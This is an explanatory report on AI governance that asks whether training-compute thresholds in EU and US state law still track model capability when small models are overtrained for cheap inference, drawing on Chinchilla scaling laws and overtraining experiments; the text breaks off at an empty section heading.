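# Can training-compute monitoring track AI capability once models are trained for cheap inference?

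## What training compute is, who monitors it and why

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Governments and researchers monitor it because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and because developers can estimate it before the model exists. The European Union and three American states have laws that use it to decide which models need closer scrutiny.

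Training compute is only a proxy for capability. Many developers now train fairly small models on far more data than would produce the best model for a given amount of training compute, because small models cost less to run. This practice, called overtraining, changes what a compute total implies about a model. Better algorithms, extra training after the first long run and longer reasoning during use also change it, often by more. People tend to group all of these together, although they alter the relationship between compute and capability in different directions and by different amounts.

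### From parameters and tokens to one number

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and usually longest phase of training, the model predicts the next token in a huge body of general text. The computer measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process trillions of times.

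Researchers call the measure of error the loss, and a lower loss is better. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token (the natural logarithm of 2). If it gives a probability of only one quarter, the loss is 1.39. Developers average the loss over many tokens.

Post-training is all later training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers. Inference is running the trained model to produce output.

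Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. Chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for operations per second, which measure a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with an Nvidia A100 chip. Its top speed is 312 trillion operations per second, so in a week at that speed it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the main European threshold, would take about a thousand such chips a year. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the run would need more of them.

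For most language models there is a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

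The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the same formula and apply it to several unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Another has 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, using about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 1.7 times the training compute of the larger model, for less than a sixth of the parameters. The larger model had around 870 training tokens per parameter and the smaller one had 60,000. Both are heavily overtrained compared with the compute-optimal ratio, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute and is about 20 tokens per parameter by a common rule of thumb. A regulator who saw only the two compute totals would rank the smaller model higher, but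 couldn't tell from them whether it is more capable.

D counts every token processed, including repeats. In another of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. The formula also assumes a "dense" model, which uses every parameter to process every token. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, N has to be the number in use. The formula covers only the training run that D refers to, so post-training compute must be added separately if the total is meant to include it.

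A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran at half their top speed. The Commission accepts any method that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. The legal thresholds are a factor of ten or more apart, so an error of that size matters only for models very near a threshold.

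### Reported totals and hardware signals

Regulators had fairly clear reasons to settle on training compute. Heim and Koessler point out that it's cheap to calculate, that developers can estimate it before training, and that outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without learning how the model works. The Commission adds that it combines parameters and data into a single number, so regulators can set one threshold instead of two. However, that number doesn't show how compute is split between parameters and data.

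Monitoring takes two forms. A developer can calculate the total compute used to train a particular model and report it, or outsiders can infer how much training is possible or under way from chip sales, data centres and electricity supply.

The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's training compute before the large pretraining run begins, since they have to reserve the chips anyway. A developer who expects to cross the European 10^25 threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing it, giving a figure to two significant digits and explaining the method used. Developers who expect to stay below the threshold are to keep tracking the total through training and for the rest of the model's life. A total reported before pretraining is a forecast. It becomes more certain when pretraining ends, and it can still grow during post-training.

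The public usually learns a model's total training compute later, if at all. If the developer publishes the model's parameter and token counts at release, anyone can use the formula to calculate the total. Otherwise, research groups such as Epoch AI estimate it after release from whatever evidence they can find.

Hardware signals can come earlier than any of this, because somebody has to build and power a data centre before a model can train in it. They also reveal less about any one model. For the chip-based calculation, an outsider may be able to estimate how many chips a site holds and how fast they are, but not how long a given run lasted or how well it used them. The same chips can also serve users instead of training models. The US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had a separate reporting rule for computing clusters, based on operations per second. Heim and Koessler stress that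 such a rule covers possession of equipment, which its owner may use to train or run models.

### The legal thresholds in December 2026

The table covers the European rules and the two American laws that have served as models for others. The last column gives their status in early December 2026.

| Rule | Line | Effect of crossing it | Counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning? | Counts compute used to generate training data? | Status |
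|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (Commission guideline) | 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Indication that the basic duties on documentation and copyright apply | Yes, as it updates parameters | No, on the guideline's wording | Duties apply since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | Yes | Yes, including discarded samples, unless the data are publicly accessible | As above |
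| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Developer counts as a "frontier developer" | Yes | Not mentioned | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | As in California | Yes | Not mentioned | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The lower European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is only indicative. Under the guidelines, a model above it that does only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, falls outside the rules for general-purpose models, but a broadly capable model below it can still be covered. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not formally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines do set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

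The Act itself sets the 10^25 threshold. Models above it are presumed to pose a systemic risk, but a developer can contest this, with the burden of proving that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, gained its powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that amendments that took effect a week earlier gave companies more time to meet other duties but did not change those for general-purpose models.

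The Commission has the power to change the threshold but has not done so. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to change it, with tens of models expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. The Commission had not committed to a change at that point.

California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the definition almost word for word. Both laws put their heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on frontier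 developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Californian law is already in effect, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed a third law on 6 July 2026. It borrows heavily from the other two and adds compulsory independent audits, as described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, although the requirements for safety frameworks and audits do not apply until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

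Under the European rules, authorities receive a figure for training compute. In the Californian and New York laws, compute determines which developers have duties, but neither law requires developers to publish the total in their transparency reports. New York's new office can ask for further information in the disclosure statements that large developers must file, so it may still collect the figure.

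The thresholds also differ in what compute they count. The European 10^25 threshold has the broadest count. As a general rule, the Commission asks developers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training text and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines exempt safety testing, exploratory research, failed experiments, the training of separate reward models, and the training of a "parent" model in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The lower threshold counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

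As a result, the same model can have two or three correct totals, and comparing models means little unless their totals include the same things. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should count only pretraining. They said that the research linking compute to loss describes pretraining, and that counting repeated fine-tuning would require constant recalculation for little gain, since fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Lawmakers instead chose to count more than pretraining. The choice hardly changes a total at those percentages, but it matters much more if post-training takes up a large share of the compute.

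President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but most state bills still use that figure as their reference point, according to CSIS's comparison of frontier AI laws, *Toward a Federal Framework*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that a newer federal order, from June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme with no compute figure and leaves the definition to the director of the National Security Agency. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would use 10^26 again, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill might also limit what states can require, though its sponsors are still rewriting that part.

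The American threshold is ten times the European one, so it covers far fewer models. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by Epoch AI of three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. This is probably an undercount, since it can include only models whose compute outsiders have enough evidence to estimate. Crowell & Moring quote projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

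### Cheap inference and long inference

Two ideas with similar names need keeping apart. Inference-optimal training is a decision about how to build a model. Producing one token takes roughly 2N operations, so a model's running cost grows with its size. If users will eventually draw T tokens from it, the compute over its whole life is about

6ND + 2NT

and when T is very large it pays to make N small and make up for it with a larger D. In the Commission's examples, the 600-million-parameter model needs about 1.2 billion operations per token and the 3.8-billion-parameter model about 7.6 billion. Developers who expect heavy use therefore overtrain. The extra tokens do show up in the training total.

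Inference scaling means letting a trained model use more computation on each task. The model may produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or attempt the task many times and keep the best result. None of this adds to training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined how the main threshold rules treat inference and found that none of them attaches an obligation to it.

Inference-optimal training and inference scaling interact, since a model that is cheap per token is also cheap to let reason at length. But they create separate measurement problems. The training-compute total is complete for an inference-optimal model but hard to interpret, while under inference scaling it leaves out part of what makes the system capable.

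### Three tests of "tracking capability"

Whether compute "tracks" capability depends on what one wants from it, and the laws themselves want at least three things.

A regulator can use total training compute to estimate roughly what a model can do only while the same compute keeps producing about the same capability. Californian law defines catastrophic risk partly by fixed abilities, such as giving expert-level help in making a biological weapon. If methods improve, a fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations will no longer correspond to a fixed level of ability, and a model at the threshold in 2027 will be able to do more than one at the threshold in 2023.

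The **ranking** test is whether the model trained with more compute is also the more capable one. The AI Act relies on this test because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a standard the Commission expects to rise over time. A ranking can stay accurate after changes that make the first test fail. If every developer's methods improve at the same pace, compute totals understate capability by more each year, but the order of the models stays the same. The order becomes unreliable when developers' methods differ, for example when one overtrains heavily and another doesn't, or when one has much better post-training.

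A **warning** has to arrive early enough for someone to act on it, so timing matters more than accuracy. Growth in data centres may show that more capable models are coming without showing who will build them, which is useless for ranking but still gives a government time to prepare. An estimate that researchers publish after a model's release comes too late to be a warning, however exact it is. A notification filed before pretraining could serve as one if the forecast holds and the developer's later work on the model doesn't change its capabilities too much.

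## What scaling laws predict about overtrained models

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens. Scaling laws predict that a model trained past the compute-optimal point will be worse than the best model the same training compute could have produced. Judging the model by its training compute therefore overstates its capability, while judging it by its parameter count understates it. The size of both errors depends on constants that researchers know only roughly.

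### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because even an ideal predictor can't predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The other letters are constants estimated from the runs. Because the terms are added, more data reduces the third term but not the loss that comes from the model being small.

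The compute-optimal split follows from the formula. With a fixed budget C ≈ 6ND, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. At the best split, the gain from the extra parameters exactly cancels the harm from the missing tokens:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Combining this with the budget gives

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens both grow with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute means ten times as many of each. The ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this and notes that the measured exponents are close enough to equal for the ratio to be nearly constant. A single rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, can therefore work for models of very different sizes.

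Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. They calculated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters, and trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens. This model, Chinchilla, scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

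Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter and GPT-3 on about two, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so both were well below the compute-optimal ratio. For models like these, using fewer parameters and more data improved capability without more training compute. Past the optimal ratio, the same change lowers capability for a given amount of training compute.

### Two sets of constants

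The original constants contained a mistake. For Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper and refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Their results differed from the originals, whose confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors explained that the fitting software had stopped too early. The paper had also rounded its exponents enough to bias predictions. The table gives the unrounded originals.

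| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 |
| Epoch AI refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 |

For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the original constants give an optimal model of 40 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, or about 60 tokens per parameter. The refit gives 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter. The refit is probably the better guide, because its result is very close to the Chinchilla model and agrees with two other estimation methods in the DeepMind paper. It is still imprecise, with a standard error for B of about 1,300, more than half the value of B. The calculations below use both sets of constants, partly because much of the later literature was built on the originals.

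### Adding the cost of inference

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem around. Instead of fixing the training budget and looking for the lowest loss, they fixed the loss and looked for the lowest combined cost of training and use. The developer should minimise the lifetime total from the previous section, 6ND + 2NT, among all pairs of N and D that give the chosen loss. T covers both the input and the output tokens of all expected use. Sardana and colleagues prove that this has no neat solution for N and D once T is above zero, so they solve it numerically. But setting the derivative to zero does give a simple condition:

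αA/N^α = (1 + T/3D) × βB/D^β

T/3D is the compute expected for inference divided by the compute used for training (2NT divided by 6ND). With no inference, the bracket equals one and the condition is the same as Chinchilla's. If the developer expects to use as much compute for inference as for training, the bracket equals two, and the optimal model has a larger loss from small size and a smaller loss from limited data than Chinchilla's condition would give. A developer who expects more use should train a smaller model for longer.

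The shift toward smaller models trained on more data is slight when expected demand is modest. To match the quality of a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model when expecting 100 billion tokens of inference, Sardana and colleagues recommend training a 6-billion-parameter model on 1.18 times as much data. To match a 30-billion-parameter model when expecting 10 trillion tokens, they recommend 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much data, which cuts total compute by 28%.

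These figures understate the financial incentive, because an operation costs much more during inference than during training. Chips typically reach 40% to 60% of their top speed in training but may reach only about 1% when producing output one token at a time. In one of the paper's examples, with the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion tokens of use, the Chinchilla-style model needs only 1.3% more compute than the compute-minimising model but costs 36% more than the cost-minimising one. All this assumes that a developer can forecast demand before training, and that demand depends on a model's quality rather than its size.

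In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) reports that demand for inference rose far faster than developers had expected after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that the leading models shrank. He estimated that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had several times fewer parameters than GPT-4. Meta used much more compute to train Llama 3 70B than Llama 2 70B without making the model larger. Erdil also credits distillation and the one-time switch to Chinchilla's ratios, so overtraining explains only part of the shrinkage.

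### How much extra compute a smaller model needs

Suppose a developer wants the loss of a certain compute-optimal model but with only a fraction s of its parameters. The smaller model has a larger parameter term, so its data term must shrink by the same amount. It therefore needs t times as many tokens, where

t = [1 − (β/α)(s^(−α) − 1)]^(−1/β)

and s × t times the training compute. The budget cancels out, as do A, B and E, so the penalty depends only on the two exponents and is the same for small and large models.

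| Size relative to compute-optimal | Tokens needed, original constants | Compute needed, original constants | Tokens needed, refit | Compute needed, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.4× | 1.03× | 1.4× | 1.03× |
| 50% | 2.4× | 1.2× | 2.5× | 1.3× |
| 40% | 3.6× | 1.4× | 3.9× | 1.6× |
| 30% | 6.9× | 2.1× | 8.7× | 2.6× |
| 20% | 27× | 5.4× | 70× | 14× |

Halving a model from its compute-optimal size while keeping the same loss takes 20–25% more training compute but halves the compute needed for each token it generates, which makes moderate overtraining attractive. The extra training compute rises steeply as the model shrinks further. The required number of training tokens becomes infinite at about 10% of the optimal size under the original constants, and at about 15% under the refit. Below that size, the parameter term alone exceeds the target loss, so no amount of data is enough.

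In *Go smol or go home*, De Vries argued that spending more compute brings diminishing returns once a model reaches a "critical" size, which he put at around 30% of the optimum. With the original constants, the formula requires roughly twice as much compute at that size as at the optimum, but it has no sharp break there. Sardana and colleagues found no critical size in their own training runs either, although they didn't rule one out at more extreme ratios.

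### What the formula implies for actual models

The same calculation also works in reverse. Given an overtrained model, one can predict its loss and then find the smallest amount of training compute that would have reached the same loss. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, is a well-documented example. It has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

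For Llama 3 8B, the refit constants give a parameter term of 0.173 and a data term of 0.032, for a predicted loss of 2.02. A compute-optimal model with the same loss would have about 34 billion parameters, train on about 640 billion tokens, and need 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. By this estimate, Llama 3 8B used 5.5 times as much training compute as the compute-optimal model would. The original constants give a ratio of 2.5.

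The next table repeats the calculation for other combinations of model size and training data. The first two rows are the European Commission's unnamed examples from the previous section. The fourth is a hypothetical model the size of Llama 3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, the same number as the Commission's smaller example.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute-optimal equivalent, original constants | Compute-optimal equivalent, refit |
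|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 | 4.0 × 10^22 (1.9× less) | 2.3 × 10^22 (3.3× less) |
| 0.6 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^21 (32× less) | 1.6 × 10^21 (81× less) |
| Llama 3 8B, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^23 (2.5× less) | 1.3 × 10^23 (5.5× less) |
| 8 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^23 (3.9× less) | 1.7 × 10^23 (10× less) |
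| Llama 3 70B, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^24 (1.1× less) | 3.7 × 10^24 (1.7× less) |

Both fits predict a clearly higher loss for the 600-million-parameter model in the Commission's pair, even though it used more training compute.

The two rows with 8 billion parameters show diminishing returns. Going from 15 to 36 trillion tokens multiplies training compute by 2.4 but raises the compute-optimal equivalent by only about a quarter under the refit. Training compute could keep rising indefinitely, but a model of that size could never do better than a compute-optimal one trained with 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP under the refit (2.6 × 10^24 under the original constants).

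For Llama 3 70B the gap is small. Solving the formula directly gives a factor of 1.7. A post on the blog Educating Silicon, which also uses the refit, gives a factor of about three, but that figure comes from looking up the model's tokens-per-parameter ratio in a column that lists total tokens.

Parameter count errs in the other direction and gives too low an estimate. According to the refit, a compute-optimal model with 8 billion parameters would have used about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. Someone who knew only the size of Llama 3 8B and assumed compute-optimal training would underestimate its compute-optimal equivalent by a factor of about 17. The original constants give the same factor.

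The hardware needed to run a model is a misleading guide to its capability in the same way. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, while the 34-billion-parameter model with the same predicted loss needs 68. As overtraining spreads, modest machines can run models as capable as those that would once have needed much larger machines.

These figures extrapolate the formula well beyond the data it was fitted to. Most of DeepMind's runs used fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, and none used more than 500 billion tokens. Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, and on thirty times as many tokens as the longest of those runs. The original constants predict a lower loss for it than for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, but the refit constants predict a higher one. Neither prediction accounts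 for the better data and methods that Meta had four years after GPT-3.

Other work confirms that the Chinchilla formula extrapolates badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits DeepMind's whole dataset well, but that its predictions for larger runs get worse the further their compute is from that of the runs used to fit it. *Skaling* (2026) compares the formula with a rival on runs far outside the fitted range. The two had similar errors in one test, but in another, where both were fitted to a different selection of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times the rival's.

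The formula may overestimate how much overtrained models gain from extra data. Sardana and colleagues found this error in a fit to runs with ordinary ratios by comparing it with fits that added increasingly overtrained runs. If the constants used here have the same error, the true gaps are larger than those in the table.

Models with equal loss may also differ in ability. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that models below a certain size can't learn rare, complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up their capacity. This too would make total training compute overstate what a small model can do.

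### Whether overtraining lets capable models slip under a threshold

According to the scaling laws, overtraining moves a model of given capability towards a compute threshold or over it. Compute-optimal training is, by definition, the way to reach a given loss with the least training compute, so any overtrained model with the same loss, made with the same methods, took more compute to train. People often worry that developers can now make small, capable models that fall below compute thresholds. Overtraining, which they sometimes name as the reason, makes this harder.

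By the refit, a compute-optimal run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP produces a model with about 310 billion parameters from 5.3 trillion tokens. A model with 30% as many parameters would need 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP to match it. If models differ only in how overtrained they are, a threshold errs by including models that are less capable than compute-optimal models trained with the same compute.

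The worry may come partly from the years around 2022, when developers moved from models like Gopher to models like Chinchilla, which were smaller and better for the same compute. This was a correction towards the optimum that developers could make only once, though from outside it looked like overtraining. A threshold based on parameter count would have the weakness that critics describe, but none of the laws in the previous section uses one.

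The published arguments that capable models can fall below compute thresholds mostly rest on other causes:

- *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that small models trained with fewer resources on smaller datasets can reach the frontier of capability, and points to more efficient training methods. Overtraining uses larger datasets and more compute.
- Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a threshold might match those above it if its users let it spend much more computation on each task.
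- Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points to post-training, which can add a lot of capability for little compute, and to distillation, where existing measures miss some of the compute that matters.

Ruiloba Portilla discusses overtraining as an aid to training later models. Overtrained models are cheap to run, so developers can use them to generate large amounts of high-quality reasoning text for that training. He could not observe whether developers were doing this at scale. He also found that, for a given amount of inference, models with more training compute still scored higher.

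For these reasons, a compute total can understate capability. A small, overtrained modern model can easily outperform an older model that used more compute, because better algorithms, data or post-training more than make up for the capability lost to overtraining.

Inference compute complicates the result in one respect. The comparisons so far give each model one attempt at each answer. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, instead give every model the same inference compute budget. A model with N parameters that makes k attempts uses about 2Nk operations per token, so a model a tenth of the size gets ten times as many attempts. They add to the Chinchilla formula a term that falls as k rises, and the best model for a given training budget becomes much smaller and more overtrained.

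They also trained models to check this. With equal training compute, a 37-million-parameter model making about 27 attempts per item gave at least one correct answer on 49.9% of items in LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The best Chinchilla-style model had 455 million parameters, so the inference budget allowed it about two attempts per item, and it scored 27.3%.

So the ranking of two models with the same training compute can reverse when users spend the same amount on running each one. This doesn't make the overtrained model better at a single attempt, and counting any correct answer as a success is realistic only where somebody can recognise the right one. The study also covered only simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters. But its result means that the claim "overtraining makes compute overstate capability" applies to models given the same number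 of attempts, rather than to systems given the same budget.

### Uniform and uneven overtraining

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute C and the number of tokens per parameter, M. If α and β are equal, it becomes

L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) × C^(−η)

where η is half of α, and a and b are constants. Tokens per parameter affect only the bracket. If every developer trains at the same ratio, the bracket is the same for all of them and the loss falls steadily as compute rises. The order of the models by compute is then their order by predicted loss, whether the common ratio is 20 or 640. This order holds even if α and β differ.

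If the whole industry moved from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter, model rankings would stay the same, but a fixed compute threshold would correspond to a lower level of capability, if nothing else changed. Some of the actual shift has been industry-wide. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to their compute-optimal size, so the typical compute total overstates capability by a growing amount.

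Training compute ranks models less reliably when developers overtrain to different degrees. With the refit's exponents, a model trained at 10 times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters uses about 1.6 times as much training compute as a compute-optimal model with the same loss. At 100 times the optimal ratio, the factor is about 5.5, and at 1,000 times it is about 32. If all models lie between the optimum and 100 times the optimum, overtraining can reverse the order of two models only when their training compute differs by less than a factor of about 5.5. The American compute threshold is ten times the European one, so within that range overtraining alone could not make a model at the European threshold better than one at the American threshold.

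When some models are more overtrained than others, training compute can still rank them correctly but understate the gap between them. Meta trained both Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, so the smaller one is far more overtrained. The larger model used almost nine times as much compute, but under the refit, their compute-optimal equivalents differ in compute by a factor of 28.

It's hard to correct a ranking for overtraining, even when developers publish parameter and token counts, because the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues, who found that higher-quality data calls for fewer tokens per parameter. Two developers could both train at 500 tokens per parameter and still overtrain by different amounts, and outsiders rarely know enough about the data to tell.

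## Experiments with models trained far past the compute-optimal point

Researchers have tested the scaling formula by training models far past the compute-optimal ratio. Loss kept falling throughout these runs, but at the highest ratios it fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary runs predicts. Training compute therefore overstates the capability of heavily overtrained models, probably by more than we calculated in the previous section. In some experiments, longer pretraining also made small models perform worse after fine-tuning, which the formula doesn't account for.

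Controlled experiments can show cause and effect because they can change only the number of parameters or tokens, while released models also differ in data, architecture and method. But the experiments are small. The largest model in the loss experiments below has 17 billion parameters and took at most about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than 1/250 of the European threshold of 10^25. The experiments also used dense models, so they don't test mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

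### Loss at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

In the two main studies, both from 2024, Sardana and colleagues trained models to check their cost calculations, and Gadre and colleagues tested whether small runs could predict large overtrained ones. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (Bian, Yan and Venkataraman, 2025) also varied the shape of the models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used larger models and predicted benchmark scores directly.

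| Study | Models | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sardana and colleagues | 47 | 150 million to 6 billion | 10 to 10,000 | Loss; average score on tasks in five categories |
| Gadre and colleagues | 104 | 11 million to 6.9 billion | 5 to 640 | Loss; average error on 17 tasks |
| Bian and colleagues | 63 | 80 million to about 1 billion | 20 to 160 | Loss; task scores; response time |
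| Krajewski and colleagues | 130 | Up to 17 billion | Up to 160 | Accuracy on 12 benchmarks |

Sardana and colleagues trained only their smallest model to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Its loss was still falling at that point, although each further improvement took exponentially more tokens. They trained the larger models to at most 1,000 tokens per parameter, and those showed no plateau either. Average task scores rose as loss fell. Llama 3 8B, at 1,875 tokens per parameter, is beyond the range they tested for models of similar size. The European Commission's example of a 600-million-parameter model, at 60,000, is beyond anything in the table.

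A formula fitted only to ordinary runs makes extra data look more useful than it is, and it can also get the constants badly wrong. Fitting only runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter gave an estimate of 0.17 for E, the loss of an ideal predictor. Fitting all the runs gave 1.45, but even that fit described the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model poorly. The researchers suspect that the formula isn't flexible enough to cover very small and larger models together.

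Gadre and colleagues predicted loss more successfully, over a narrower range. They fitted their version of the formula to five small runs, four at 20 tokens per parameter and one, of an 11-million-parameter model, at 320. They then used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter. The prediction was off by 0.7%, although that run used 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined. Under the refit constants from the previous section, that error corresponds to roughly a 25% difference in training compute, which is small compared with the factors of 2.5 and 5.5 calculated for Llama 3 8B.

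Both studies also support the prediction that overtraining all models to the same degree leaves their ranking intact. Loss fell with increasing compute at nearly the same rate for any fixed ratio from 20 to several hundred tokens per parameter. Gadre and colleagues found that ratios of 10, 40 and 80 were all close to optimal, so moderate differences in overtraining between developers should hardly affect a ranking.

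Correcting a compute total for overtraining requires a formula fitted to models with a wide range of tokens-per-parameter ratios. When Bian and colleagues left their overtrained runs out of the fit, the Chinchilla formula's mean squared error rose from 0.0033 to 0.98. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. If every model in a study has the same ratio, parameters and tokens rise together, and the fit can't separate their effects on the loss. Many different sets of constants then match the data equally well but give different predictions for models at other ratios.

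In one study, researchers trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. In 97.3% of comparisons, scaling laws fitted to models with freely varied combinations of size and data predicted the performance of unseen models better than laws fitted to models with fixed ratios of data to size. By the researchers' test, DeepMind's Chinchilla runs covered a wide enough spread of these combinations. The spread was too narrow in 13 of 24 published studies, though most of those fell short by less than a factor of four.

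### Loss as a measure of capability

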